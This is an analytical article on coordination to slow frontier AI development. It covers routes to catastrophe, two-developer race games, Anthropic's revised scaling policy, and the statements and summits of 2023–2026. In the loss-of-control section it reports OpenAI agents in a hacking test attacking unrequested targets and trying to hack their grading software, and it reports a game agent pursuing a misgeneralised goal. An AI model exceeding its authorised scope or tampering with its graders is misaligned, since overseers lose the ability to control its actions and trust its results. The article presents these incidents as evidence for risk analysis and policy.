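# Coordination on AI safety as a response to existential risk: the actions it involves and how much of the risk they address

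## What does coordination on AI safety mean, and what is it meant to prevent?

Coordination on AI safety means that AI companies and governments restrain themselves or work together, with each party's actions depending on what the others do. It is meant to lower the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or another disaster that humanity could not undo. It could range from two companies telling each other about an accident to a worldwide stop on building more capable systems. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build these systems, and a developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Coordination is proposed as a way to avoid this problem.

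Whether coordination on AI safety is a good response to existential risk depends on what companies and governments would have to do and how much of the danger that would remove. These questions need separate answers, because the parties could keep every promise in an agreement without reducing the main danger.

### The basic terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people, while a war that killed a hundred million people would not if civilisation recovered.

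A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse data, unlike a program that only plays chess. As AI improves, last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

Developers train these models by having a computer repeatedly adjust their internal numbers, called weights, until their outputs fit the data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. In the policy report *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) asked governments to cap training compute worldwide at 10^24 FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. They trace the extinction risk chiefly to scaling, which means making AI systems more capable by training them with more computation and data and with better methods. They point out that most applied AI research, such as cancer detection,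 has nothing to do with scaling.

Training compute captures only part of scaling, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computation while it works out an answer.

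Superintelligence, which remains hypothetical, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. One suggested path to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors and each generation speeds up the next. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process is starting across the industry. There is some outside evidence for a faster pace. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. A doubling is far from a runaway process, but one would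 expect this kind of change early in one.

### Four routes to catastrophe

The worry about losing control of AI systems dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing wrote about it. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, three things must be true at the same time. The systems must have abilities that could defeat human oversight, they must tend to use those abilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do damage.

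The middle condition, a harmful tendency, can arise without anyone intending to build it into a product. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had produced a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what people intend, and alignment is the work of preventing this.

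Some experts think the scenario implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programs it in. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of this kind, because they failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That summer, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. As Amodei recounts it, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. OpenAI understood what had happened only afterwards, which weakens the argument that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. But nobody was hurt and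 the economic damage was minimal, so the incident is weak evidence about whether an AI system could hold out against a determined effort to shut it down.

Misuse means that people use AI to do the damage deliberately, most plausibly with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That result is weak evidence that the models would help. Sceptics can fairly ask how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools, which is called its marginal risk. An engineered epidemic would also count as existential only if it killed nearly everyone or left the survivors unable to rebuild. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since someone might instruct an AI system to escape oversight, out of malice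 or a belief that AI ought to be free of it.

A small group could seize power because AI could let it watch and indoctrinate a whole population on a scale that informers and censors never managed. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, a summary of an earlier Amodei essay, lists repression by autocratic states as a plausible disaster, along with AI takeover and homemade bioweapons. It is doubtful that such a group could make its rule permanent, because it would need a lead that nobody could close, and present leads are short. WPXI cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are usually at most a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Recursive self-improvement might lengthen such a lead. The risk of a power seizure also complicates the case for restraint, because one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a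 stop is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

People could lose influence over society gradually, without an AI takeover or anyone intending harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including labour, decision-making and companionship. Companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement. Institutions also have less reason to serve people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, depends less on its citizens. The paper adds that coordination, which is meant to prevent this outcome, could itself become harder if states use AI to increase their influence over culture.

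Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding into disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected technologies. This is a good reason not to treat the slide as automatic, and it is also relevant to the seizure of power. However, Jedlička does not estimate how strong the resistance would be, and he himself expects major social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist.

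### What separates coordination from caution and from research

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's measures as voluntary and unilateral. The delay would have been coordination if Anthropic had tied the January date to a matching delay at OpenAI or Google.

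The distinction matters because caution reduces a company's lead. A six-week delay uses up roughly a ninth to a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months, and a larger share of a lead of only a few months. A company may accept that once, but it has much less reason to accept it for every new model while its rivals carry on.

Amodei hopes that good conduct will spread anyway through a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and customers, and competitors copy them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a safety-minded company at the front also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Whoever is right about the net effect, a company's example does not oblige its competitors to follow it. Some conditional policies also fall short of coordination.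 The company safety policies that Miotti and Wasil criticised in 2023 allowed a developer to drop its own limits if it thought a competitor was dangerous enough, but gave the competitor no reason to hold back.

Amodei's plan of September 2026 distinguishes measures by who must act. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries must act together to set common standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and some forms of this coordination need government support because they are legally difficult. An understanding with authoritarian governments requires states to act.

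Technical safety research is different again. It tries to find out how to make an AI system safe, whoever builds it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has chapters on assessing risk, including the risk of loss of control, and on designing trustworthy systems. (It uses "verification" for checking that a system works as specified. In debates about agreements the same word means checking that a party keeps to agreed limits.)

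Coordination to slow AI development can give safety researchers more time. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If researchers made no progress in that time, the delay would do little more than postpone the danger.

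### What the parties could do, from cheapest to dearest

| Action | What it involves | Who must act | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Developers disclose serious accidents and near misses to one another, to governments or to the public | Companies; governments, for a channel between states | Some secrecy and reputation |
| Common tests | Every developer submits its models to the same tests for dangerous abilities | Companies; government or independent testers | Time before release; sole control over who examines the model |
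| Agreed safeguards | Every developer meets the same safety and security standard once a model reaches a stated ability | Companies; a regulator, if the standard is to bind | Money and staff; the freedom to use a model that falls short |
| Waiting periods | Developers wait a fixed time before using a new model to improve its successor | All companies at or near the frontier | Weeks or months of faster research, with each generation |
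| Pacing | Developers deliberately slow gains in frontier capability without stopping them | All leading companies; governments, to permit and enforce it | Revenue, and part of their lead over anyone outside the agreement |
| Pause | Developers stop training more capable models until a stated date or condition | Every frontier developer and the states that host them | New models for the duration; income from idle capacity |
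| Halt | Developers stop indefinitely and resume only if the danger is judged to have passed | Every state that has, or could acquire, the means to train frontier models | The benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for good |

The order is rough, since a strict safeguard can set a company back more than a short wait, and Amodei wants the law to cover both. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that he proposes a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which the responsible authority could extend, while Anthropic is trying out 14 days on its own. During those 14 days, its researchers may still use a new model for safety and security work if the company has judged it safe for internal use. Where leading companies are a few months apart, a 90-day wait could erase a company's whole lead, so it is hard to see one accepting that unless its rivals wait too.

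"Pacing", "pause" and "halt" mean different things, and many arguments go wrong because people use them interchangeably. Amodei supports pacing but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) called Anthropic's delay a six-week pause but also reported that smaller-scale research continued, so the delay is better described as pacing by a single company. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The statement of October 2025 called for a halt only to building superintelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

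After a six-month pause, AI training resumes unless somebody acts to extend it, whereas a halt continues until somebody shows that the danger has passed. A pause that ends only when a demanding condition is met, such as proof that developers can control a superintelligence, is therefore effectively a halt.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, have since proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. This proposal fits none of the rows. Such a limit would restrain nobody until AI systems came near it. It would then work like a halt, except that the parties could agree to move the limit.

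## Why would a developer that fears catastrophe keep scaling?

A company that holds back loses part of its lead and removes only the danger it creates itself. If a rival's system escapes human control, the company that held back suffers along with everyone else. A developer that fears catastrophe therefore has to consider what its rivals will do and how much risk would remain if it alone stopped.

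### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. The points in this game are invented numbers that represent everything a developer cares about, including its profits and the fate of humanity.

Winning a race is worth 80 points and losing it is worth 20, so two racers with even chances can expect 50 each before counting the risk. If both show restraint, they also get 50 each. A catastrophe takes 1,000 points from each developer, and its probability is p if both race. A lone racer can be a little more careful, which lowers the probability to 0.8p and makes each developer's expected loss from catastrophe 800p points.

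| What the developers do | One developer's payoff | At p = 1% | At p = 10% | At p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 80 − 800p | 72 | 0 | −80 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 20 − 800p | 12 | −60 | −140 |
| Both race | 50 − 1000p | 40 | −50 | −150 |

If its rival holds back, a developer gets 50 by also holding back and 80 − 800p by racing. Restraint is better when 800p is more than 30, or p is above 3.75%. If the rival races, the developer gets 20 − 800p by holding back and 50 − 1000p by racing. Restraint is then better when 200p is more than 30, or p is above 15%.

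Below 3.75%, a developer scores more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race. At 1%, each ends up with 40 points, when each would have had 50 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each side gains by breaking it even if the other keeps its word.

Between 3.75% and 15%, each developer prefers restraint only if the other also holds back, which makes this an assurance game. At 10%, two developers who hold back get 50 each, and either would get 0 by racing alone, so both continue to hold back. But two developers who are already racing get −50 each, and either would get −60 by stopping alone, so both keep racing even though each would gain 100 points if they stopped together.

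If joining the race adds more than 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, a developer is better off holding back, even if a rival is racing. At 20 points, for example, joining would add 30 points to its expected winnings but 40 points to its expected loss.

A developer can sincerely fear catastrophe and still have a reason to race if its estimate p lies in the middle range and it expects its rival to race. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than (30 − 200p)/600p. This threshold is two-thirds when p is 5% and one-sixth when p is 10%, so a developer that fears catastrophe more needs less assurance that its rival will hold back.

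The top range exists only because a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose instead that one racer alone creates the whole risk, so both developers lose 1000p whenever anyone races. A developer whose rival races then gets 20 − 1000p by stopping and 50 − 1000p by racing. Racing is better by 30 points at every value of p, because stopping alone no longer makes anyone safer. The lower threshold falls to 3%, and everything above it is an assurance game. If a lone racer creates a share s of the risk, where s is more than half, the thresholds are 3%/s and 3%/(1 − s). A share of 90% puts the upper threshold at 30%.

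The realistic share depends on where the danger comes from. If developers cause catastrophe by hurrying, a single developer is safer than two because it has nobody to outrun. But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one developer is enough to cause catastrophe. Even then, fear can give a developer reason to hold back. At p = 50%, it should do so if it sees more than a 6% chance that its rival will too.

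Now suppose the developers disagree about p. Developer A thinks it is 1%, developer B thinks it is 10%, and each knows the other's estimate. A races, because at 1% racing is best whatever B does. B would restrain itself if A did, but it knows that A will race. By B's estimate, racing then gives it −50 and restraint gives it −60, so A's low estimate is enough to make both developers race.

Both would still gain from an agreement they could enforce. A would expect 50 points instead of 40, and B would expect 50 instead of −50. A therefore has a reason to sign even if B hasn't convinced it that the danger is large.

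### What published models add

Real developers usually choose how careful to be rather than face a yes-or-no decision. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this by having each team choose a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

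Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader, ahead by Δ, chooses safety s. The other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It gains nothing by overtaking when (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the leader can choose safety up to Δ/e without being challenged. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles its safety to 0.4.

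Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about capabilities, including their own. When everyone knows that the lead is close to zero, the leader can take almost no safety precautions without losing it. This complicates the case for openness between rivals. In the assurance game, a developer benefits from knowing that its rival has stopped, but sharing exactly how close each rival is may not help anyone.

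Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) also study how the safety choices of countries in a race change with what they know about capabilities. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), that study's central question is how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. In the two-developer game, the gap between winning and losing is the closest equivalent to decisiveness. If winning is worth 60 and losing 40, the thresholds fall from 3.75% and 15% to 1.25% and 5%, so a much smaller fear of catastrophe is enough to support restraint.

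*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. Two countries choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium, because the danger of an uncontrolled superintelligence can outweigh the benefit of winning. The 15% is an assumption, and a government that put the risk at 1% would have much less reason to agree to a moratorium.

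In Gan's own model, two countries both gain from joint restraint, but each is tempted to advance in secret. They can cooperate if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then, racing by both is also an equilibrium, so the countries could settle into either outcome, as in the middle range of the two-developer game. The model is modest evidence because Gan also assumed the payoffs.

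Whether a developer keeps scaling depends largely on who bears the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while only developers who ignore safety bear the risk. That assumption fits an accident that ruins the company responsible, but not extinction, which would also kill careful developers. Models of this kind therefore probably make safety look more attractive than it would be in a race where everyone shares the danger.

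The two-developer game also has only one round, whereas AI companies release model after model. Repetition can support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish the other in the next round. At p = 1%, a developer that cheats gains 22 points in the first round and loses 10 in every later round if its rival never shows restraint again. Restraint then holds if each side values the next round at least 69% as much as the present one (ignoring the chance that a catastrophe ends the game). This is a reason for hope while the race consists of many similar steps, but if recursive self-improvement gives one developer a permanent lead, there may be no next round in which to punish it.

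People do not always use repetition in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate pay, but they added to a private risk that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Unsafe play depended on the level of risk, but also on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. Participants risked only their own payoffs. If the danger had been shared, restraint would have protected them less, so the experiment may understate the temptation to race.

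Restraint becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party decides the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Probably far fewer programmes could reach the frontier, so the problem is less hopeless than the survey's count would imply.

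### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic faced a similar choice when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The September 2023 version set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic wrote that this system implicitly required it to pause training temporarily if scaling outran its ability to comply with its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

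Anthropic's pledge was always conditional in principle, although many people took it to be binding. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how the exceptions broadened. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed it whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

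Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while the others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

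In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. That left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, in a political climate hostile to regulation. Anthropic also expected that it could not meet some of the stricter requirements alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

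Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy would have required a damaging pause or slowdown if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so staff felt pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. A pledge can defeat its purpose if it gives a company a reason to underestimate danger, though Karnofsky does not think that staff made unreasonable judgements.

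Karnofsky also denies that the present situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another's pause as an opportunity. In the two-developer game, both sides prefer joint restraint to a joint race whenever p is above zero. A company in third place may prefer the race, since a standstill would leave it third. If such companies exist, Anthropic cannot persuade them to hold back by example or by offering to match their restraint, and only a law or other outside pressure would stop them. Karnofsky does not name these companies, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

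Anthropic kept some conditional commitments to delay. They apply to highly capable models, which it defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety and delay until it does. A player in an assurance game would make the same promises, but Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

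Critics objected mainly that Anthropic had broken its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause if danger passed a threshold. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Anthropic has also made its future pledges harder to believe, and a pledge can reassure a rival only if the rival expects the company to keep it even when doing so is against the company's interests.

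Mowshowitz made a different objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new policy describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep risk low, so by Anthropic's own account, anything less from the company must be insufficient. That is correct, but it does not refute Anthropic's argument that even its full compliance would be insufficient if nobody else complied.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on its models' risks. Their strongest criticism was that if the problem is collective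 action, as Anthropic argues, the company should push harder for regulation than it had done. Seven months later, its head did call for coordinated pacing and government support.

### Would a less careful developer build it anyway?

Anthropic's reasoning is part of a wider argument that restraint gives the lead to less careful or authoritarian developers. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a stop, although he also calls building AI too fast reckless. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, US President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Amodei argues that the chance of losing control depends on how carefully a developer trains its models and whether it will hold them back. If he is right, the risk depends partly on which developer is ahead.

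Gan's simulations of an illustrative scenario support part of this argument. When a rival country keeps racing, some safety rules that bind only the leading country make it less likely to cause a catastrophe but make a catastrophe more likely overall. A monthly ceiling on risk, for instance, slows the leader late in the process, when the rival can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

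However, the argument assumes that a careful developer stays careful while it races. A lead makes the world safer only if the developer uses some of it for safety work, and a company that must work at full speed to stay ahead cannot do that. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader with no margin over its rivals takes almost no precautions, however much it wants to avoid disaster. Having the more careful company in front could therefore do very little good in a close race, which is the situation the argument describes.

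Racing also changes what the rival does. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In Gan's scenario, the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so a leader that slows down also slows its rival, at least for a time, though this would not stop a determined rival.

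The best reply is that the argument applies only to holding back alone. It justifies a company in refusing a long pause that its rivals would ignore, but not one they would join. By the same reasoning, the United States and China could both keep racing because each expects the other to, even if both would prefer to stop.

Fear of an authoritarian winner makes such a bargain harder to reach. If losing the race is worth −100 points instead of 20, an even chance of winning or losing is worth −10. A developer that puts p at 10% still prefers joint restraint (50 points) to racing alone (0). But if it holds back while the rival races, it now gets −180, compared with −110 if both race. Restraint is therefore its better choice only if it thinks the rival is more than 58% likely to hold back too, up from about 17% before.

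## Is awareness of the risk a sufficient first step?

In the two-developer game, a developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. Warnings about AI can change both estimates, so campaigners usually start by issuing them. But "awareness comes first" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that nobody will accept limits on AI without awareness of the risk, that governments should secure that awareness before doing anything else, or that it will produce restraint by itself.

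### Necessary, first or enough?

The claim that awareness is necessary has the best support. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, calls a shared scientific understanding of the danger "an important first step toward collective action". It argues that such an understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it does not guarantee that countries will cooperate.

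The parties do not have to agree on how large the danger is. In the two-developer game, even a developer that estimated the risk at 1% gained from an enforceable agreement. A law can also bind a company whose managers think the danger is imaginary. Awareness is therefore necessary mainly among the people who can make and enforce a rule, and they only have to believe the danger is large enough to justify the rule.

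In October 2023, Miotti and Wasil argued for starting with awareness. The first international summit on AI safety was about to take place at Bletchley Park in England, and they wanted governments to recognise the extinction risk, acknowledge the need for limits on scaling and commit to an international project. They said a summit that endorsed only voluntary measures would be "insufficient". It would be "adequate" if everyone there acknowledged the extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit scaling, and "excellent" if leaders backed concrete limits and committed to ending the race. Under their timetable, most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year.

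Those calling for recognition of the risk had reason to hurry, because AI systems were already powerful enough to inspire action but not yet to cause extinction, and only a few companies could build them. Recognising an extinction risk also takes a government little effort, and once it has done so publicly, it will find it harder to explain why it is doing nothing.

However, leaders who became convinced tomorrow would still need a way to slow down together. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, wanted governments to be able to steer and stop AI development. He complained in a 2023 statement from the institute that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". Amodei put embedded evaluators at the start of his plan for a similar reason, since they would let outsiders check later promises. This work takes time and doesn't depend on everyone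 agreeing about the danger, so there is little reason to delay it.

Hardly anyone claims outright that awareness alone will end the race. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the closest claim, that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". This is sometimes true. In the two-developer game, a developer should hold back even against a racing rival if it thinks a race between them carries more than a 15% risk of catastrophe.

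But people have kept building AI while believing it could cause a catastrophe. Miotti and Wasil note that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10–25%. Anthropic went on scaling. He could reply that his company added much less than that to the total risk, or even reduced it. Every developer can say this, and several may sincerely believe it, so fear of the total risk does not reliably stop them.

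### Private belief, public statement and common knowledge

A developer may fear catastrophe in private or say so in public. The fear becomes common knowledge among developers when they all have it, all know that the others have it, all know that the others know this, and so on. Joint statements help create common knowledge because all the signatories can see one another's names. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) gives creating common knowledge as one of its purposes. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, for the same reason. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

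The two-developer game shows how much this can achieve. Suppose both developers privately put the risk at 10%. Each should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will do the same. But suppose each sees only an even chance that its rival is worried, and expects an unworried rival to race. Restraint is then worthwhile only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that a worried rival will hold back. If both announce their fears and believe each other, that threshold falls to one in six.

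Common knowledge of the danger makes restraint easier, but two developers who fear it will still race if each expects the other to. To hold back, each also needs to know what the other is doing. In a memo on 30 November 2026, eleven weeks after the heads of its main rivals had publicly backed a slower pace, OpenAI said it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost".

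People who sign the same statement can also disagree about what to do. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who also signed, did not know what form the tools for pacing should take. His colleague Leo Gao wrote on the statement's website that survival required a coordinated slowdown. Rivals and governments could tell from the signatures that all three saw a problem, but could learn very little about which solutions any of them would accept.

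### What followed the warnings

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and more than 30,000 people signed it. The letter also proposed registration of large concentrations of computing power, audits, and licences for developers who could prove their systems safe.

The pause never happened. In the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023), Aguirre complained that the companies acknowledged massive risks but would not say when or how they might slow down. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) that the letter was meant to make people feel safe expressing their concerns. He thought it had succeeded in this, but that the companies were "still going full steam ahead". He seems right about the public debate,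 although he described this aim only after the deadline had passed.

A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2024) pointed to a great deal of momentum, including the European Parliament's adoption of the EU's AI Act. The Act is weak evidence that the letter worked, because the European Commission had proposed it before the letter, in April 2021.

The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of experts in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They called for no specific action, which probably helped them to agree. A forum announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, noted that Meta was absent. The following week the British government announced the Bletchley summit. The timing suggests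 that the two public appeals helped to put extinction on the political agenda, though the release of ChatGPT had already drawn governments' attention.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They did not mention extinction in their declaration or agree to limit scaling, so the summit fell short of what Miotti and Wasil called "adequate".

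The summit did produce the *International AI Safety Report*, the main attempt so far at a shared scientific assessment. According to Pouget and colleagues, the British government commissioned the report with the other participants' support and gave editorial control to the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and dissent. The Irish representative found the general tone of the interim version "excessively negative".

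The contributors used only published sources, which outsiders can check, but companies keep much of the newest information about frontier models private. Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. For example, the February 2026 edition's reassurance about loss of control came only five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

A more political process might win over more governments, but it would be slower. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks 195 governments to approve each summary for policymakers line by line, and a full cycle typically takes five to seven years. Critics have accused it of softening its predictions to reach a compromise. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports on AI: a yearly one by independent scientists on advanced systems, and a slower UN one on more subjects. They also warned that countries worried about missing out on AI's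 benefits might not act on a report that covered only its risks.

That warning proved apt. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, where Bengio's team presented its interim report, 16 companies made voluntary promises about dangerous models. The full report appeared in January 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris. Despite this shared scientific picture, neither the Paris summit nor the one in New Delhi in February 2026 produced a limit on scaling. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States and Britain did not sign the closing declaration, which Britain rejected partly because it considered the text weak on national security. The hosts had also changed the event's name from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit. India called its summit the AI Impact Summit and gave much of the agenda to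 spreading AI's benefits.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the next major statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number later passed 1,200. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff from Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Washington has since agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could become part of a system for pacing development but does not itself slow it.

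On 12 September Amodei published his call to slow the pace of AI improvement. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) finds the same diagnosis in Amodei's essay and in the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. But Amodei was cautious about what Anthropic would do alone, and made any real slowdown depend on others.

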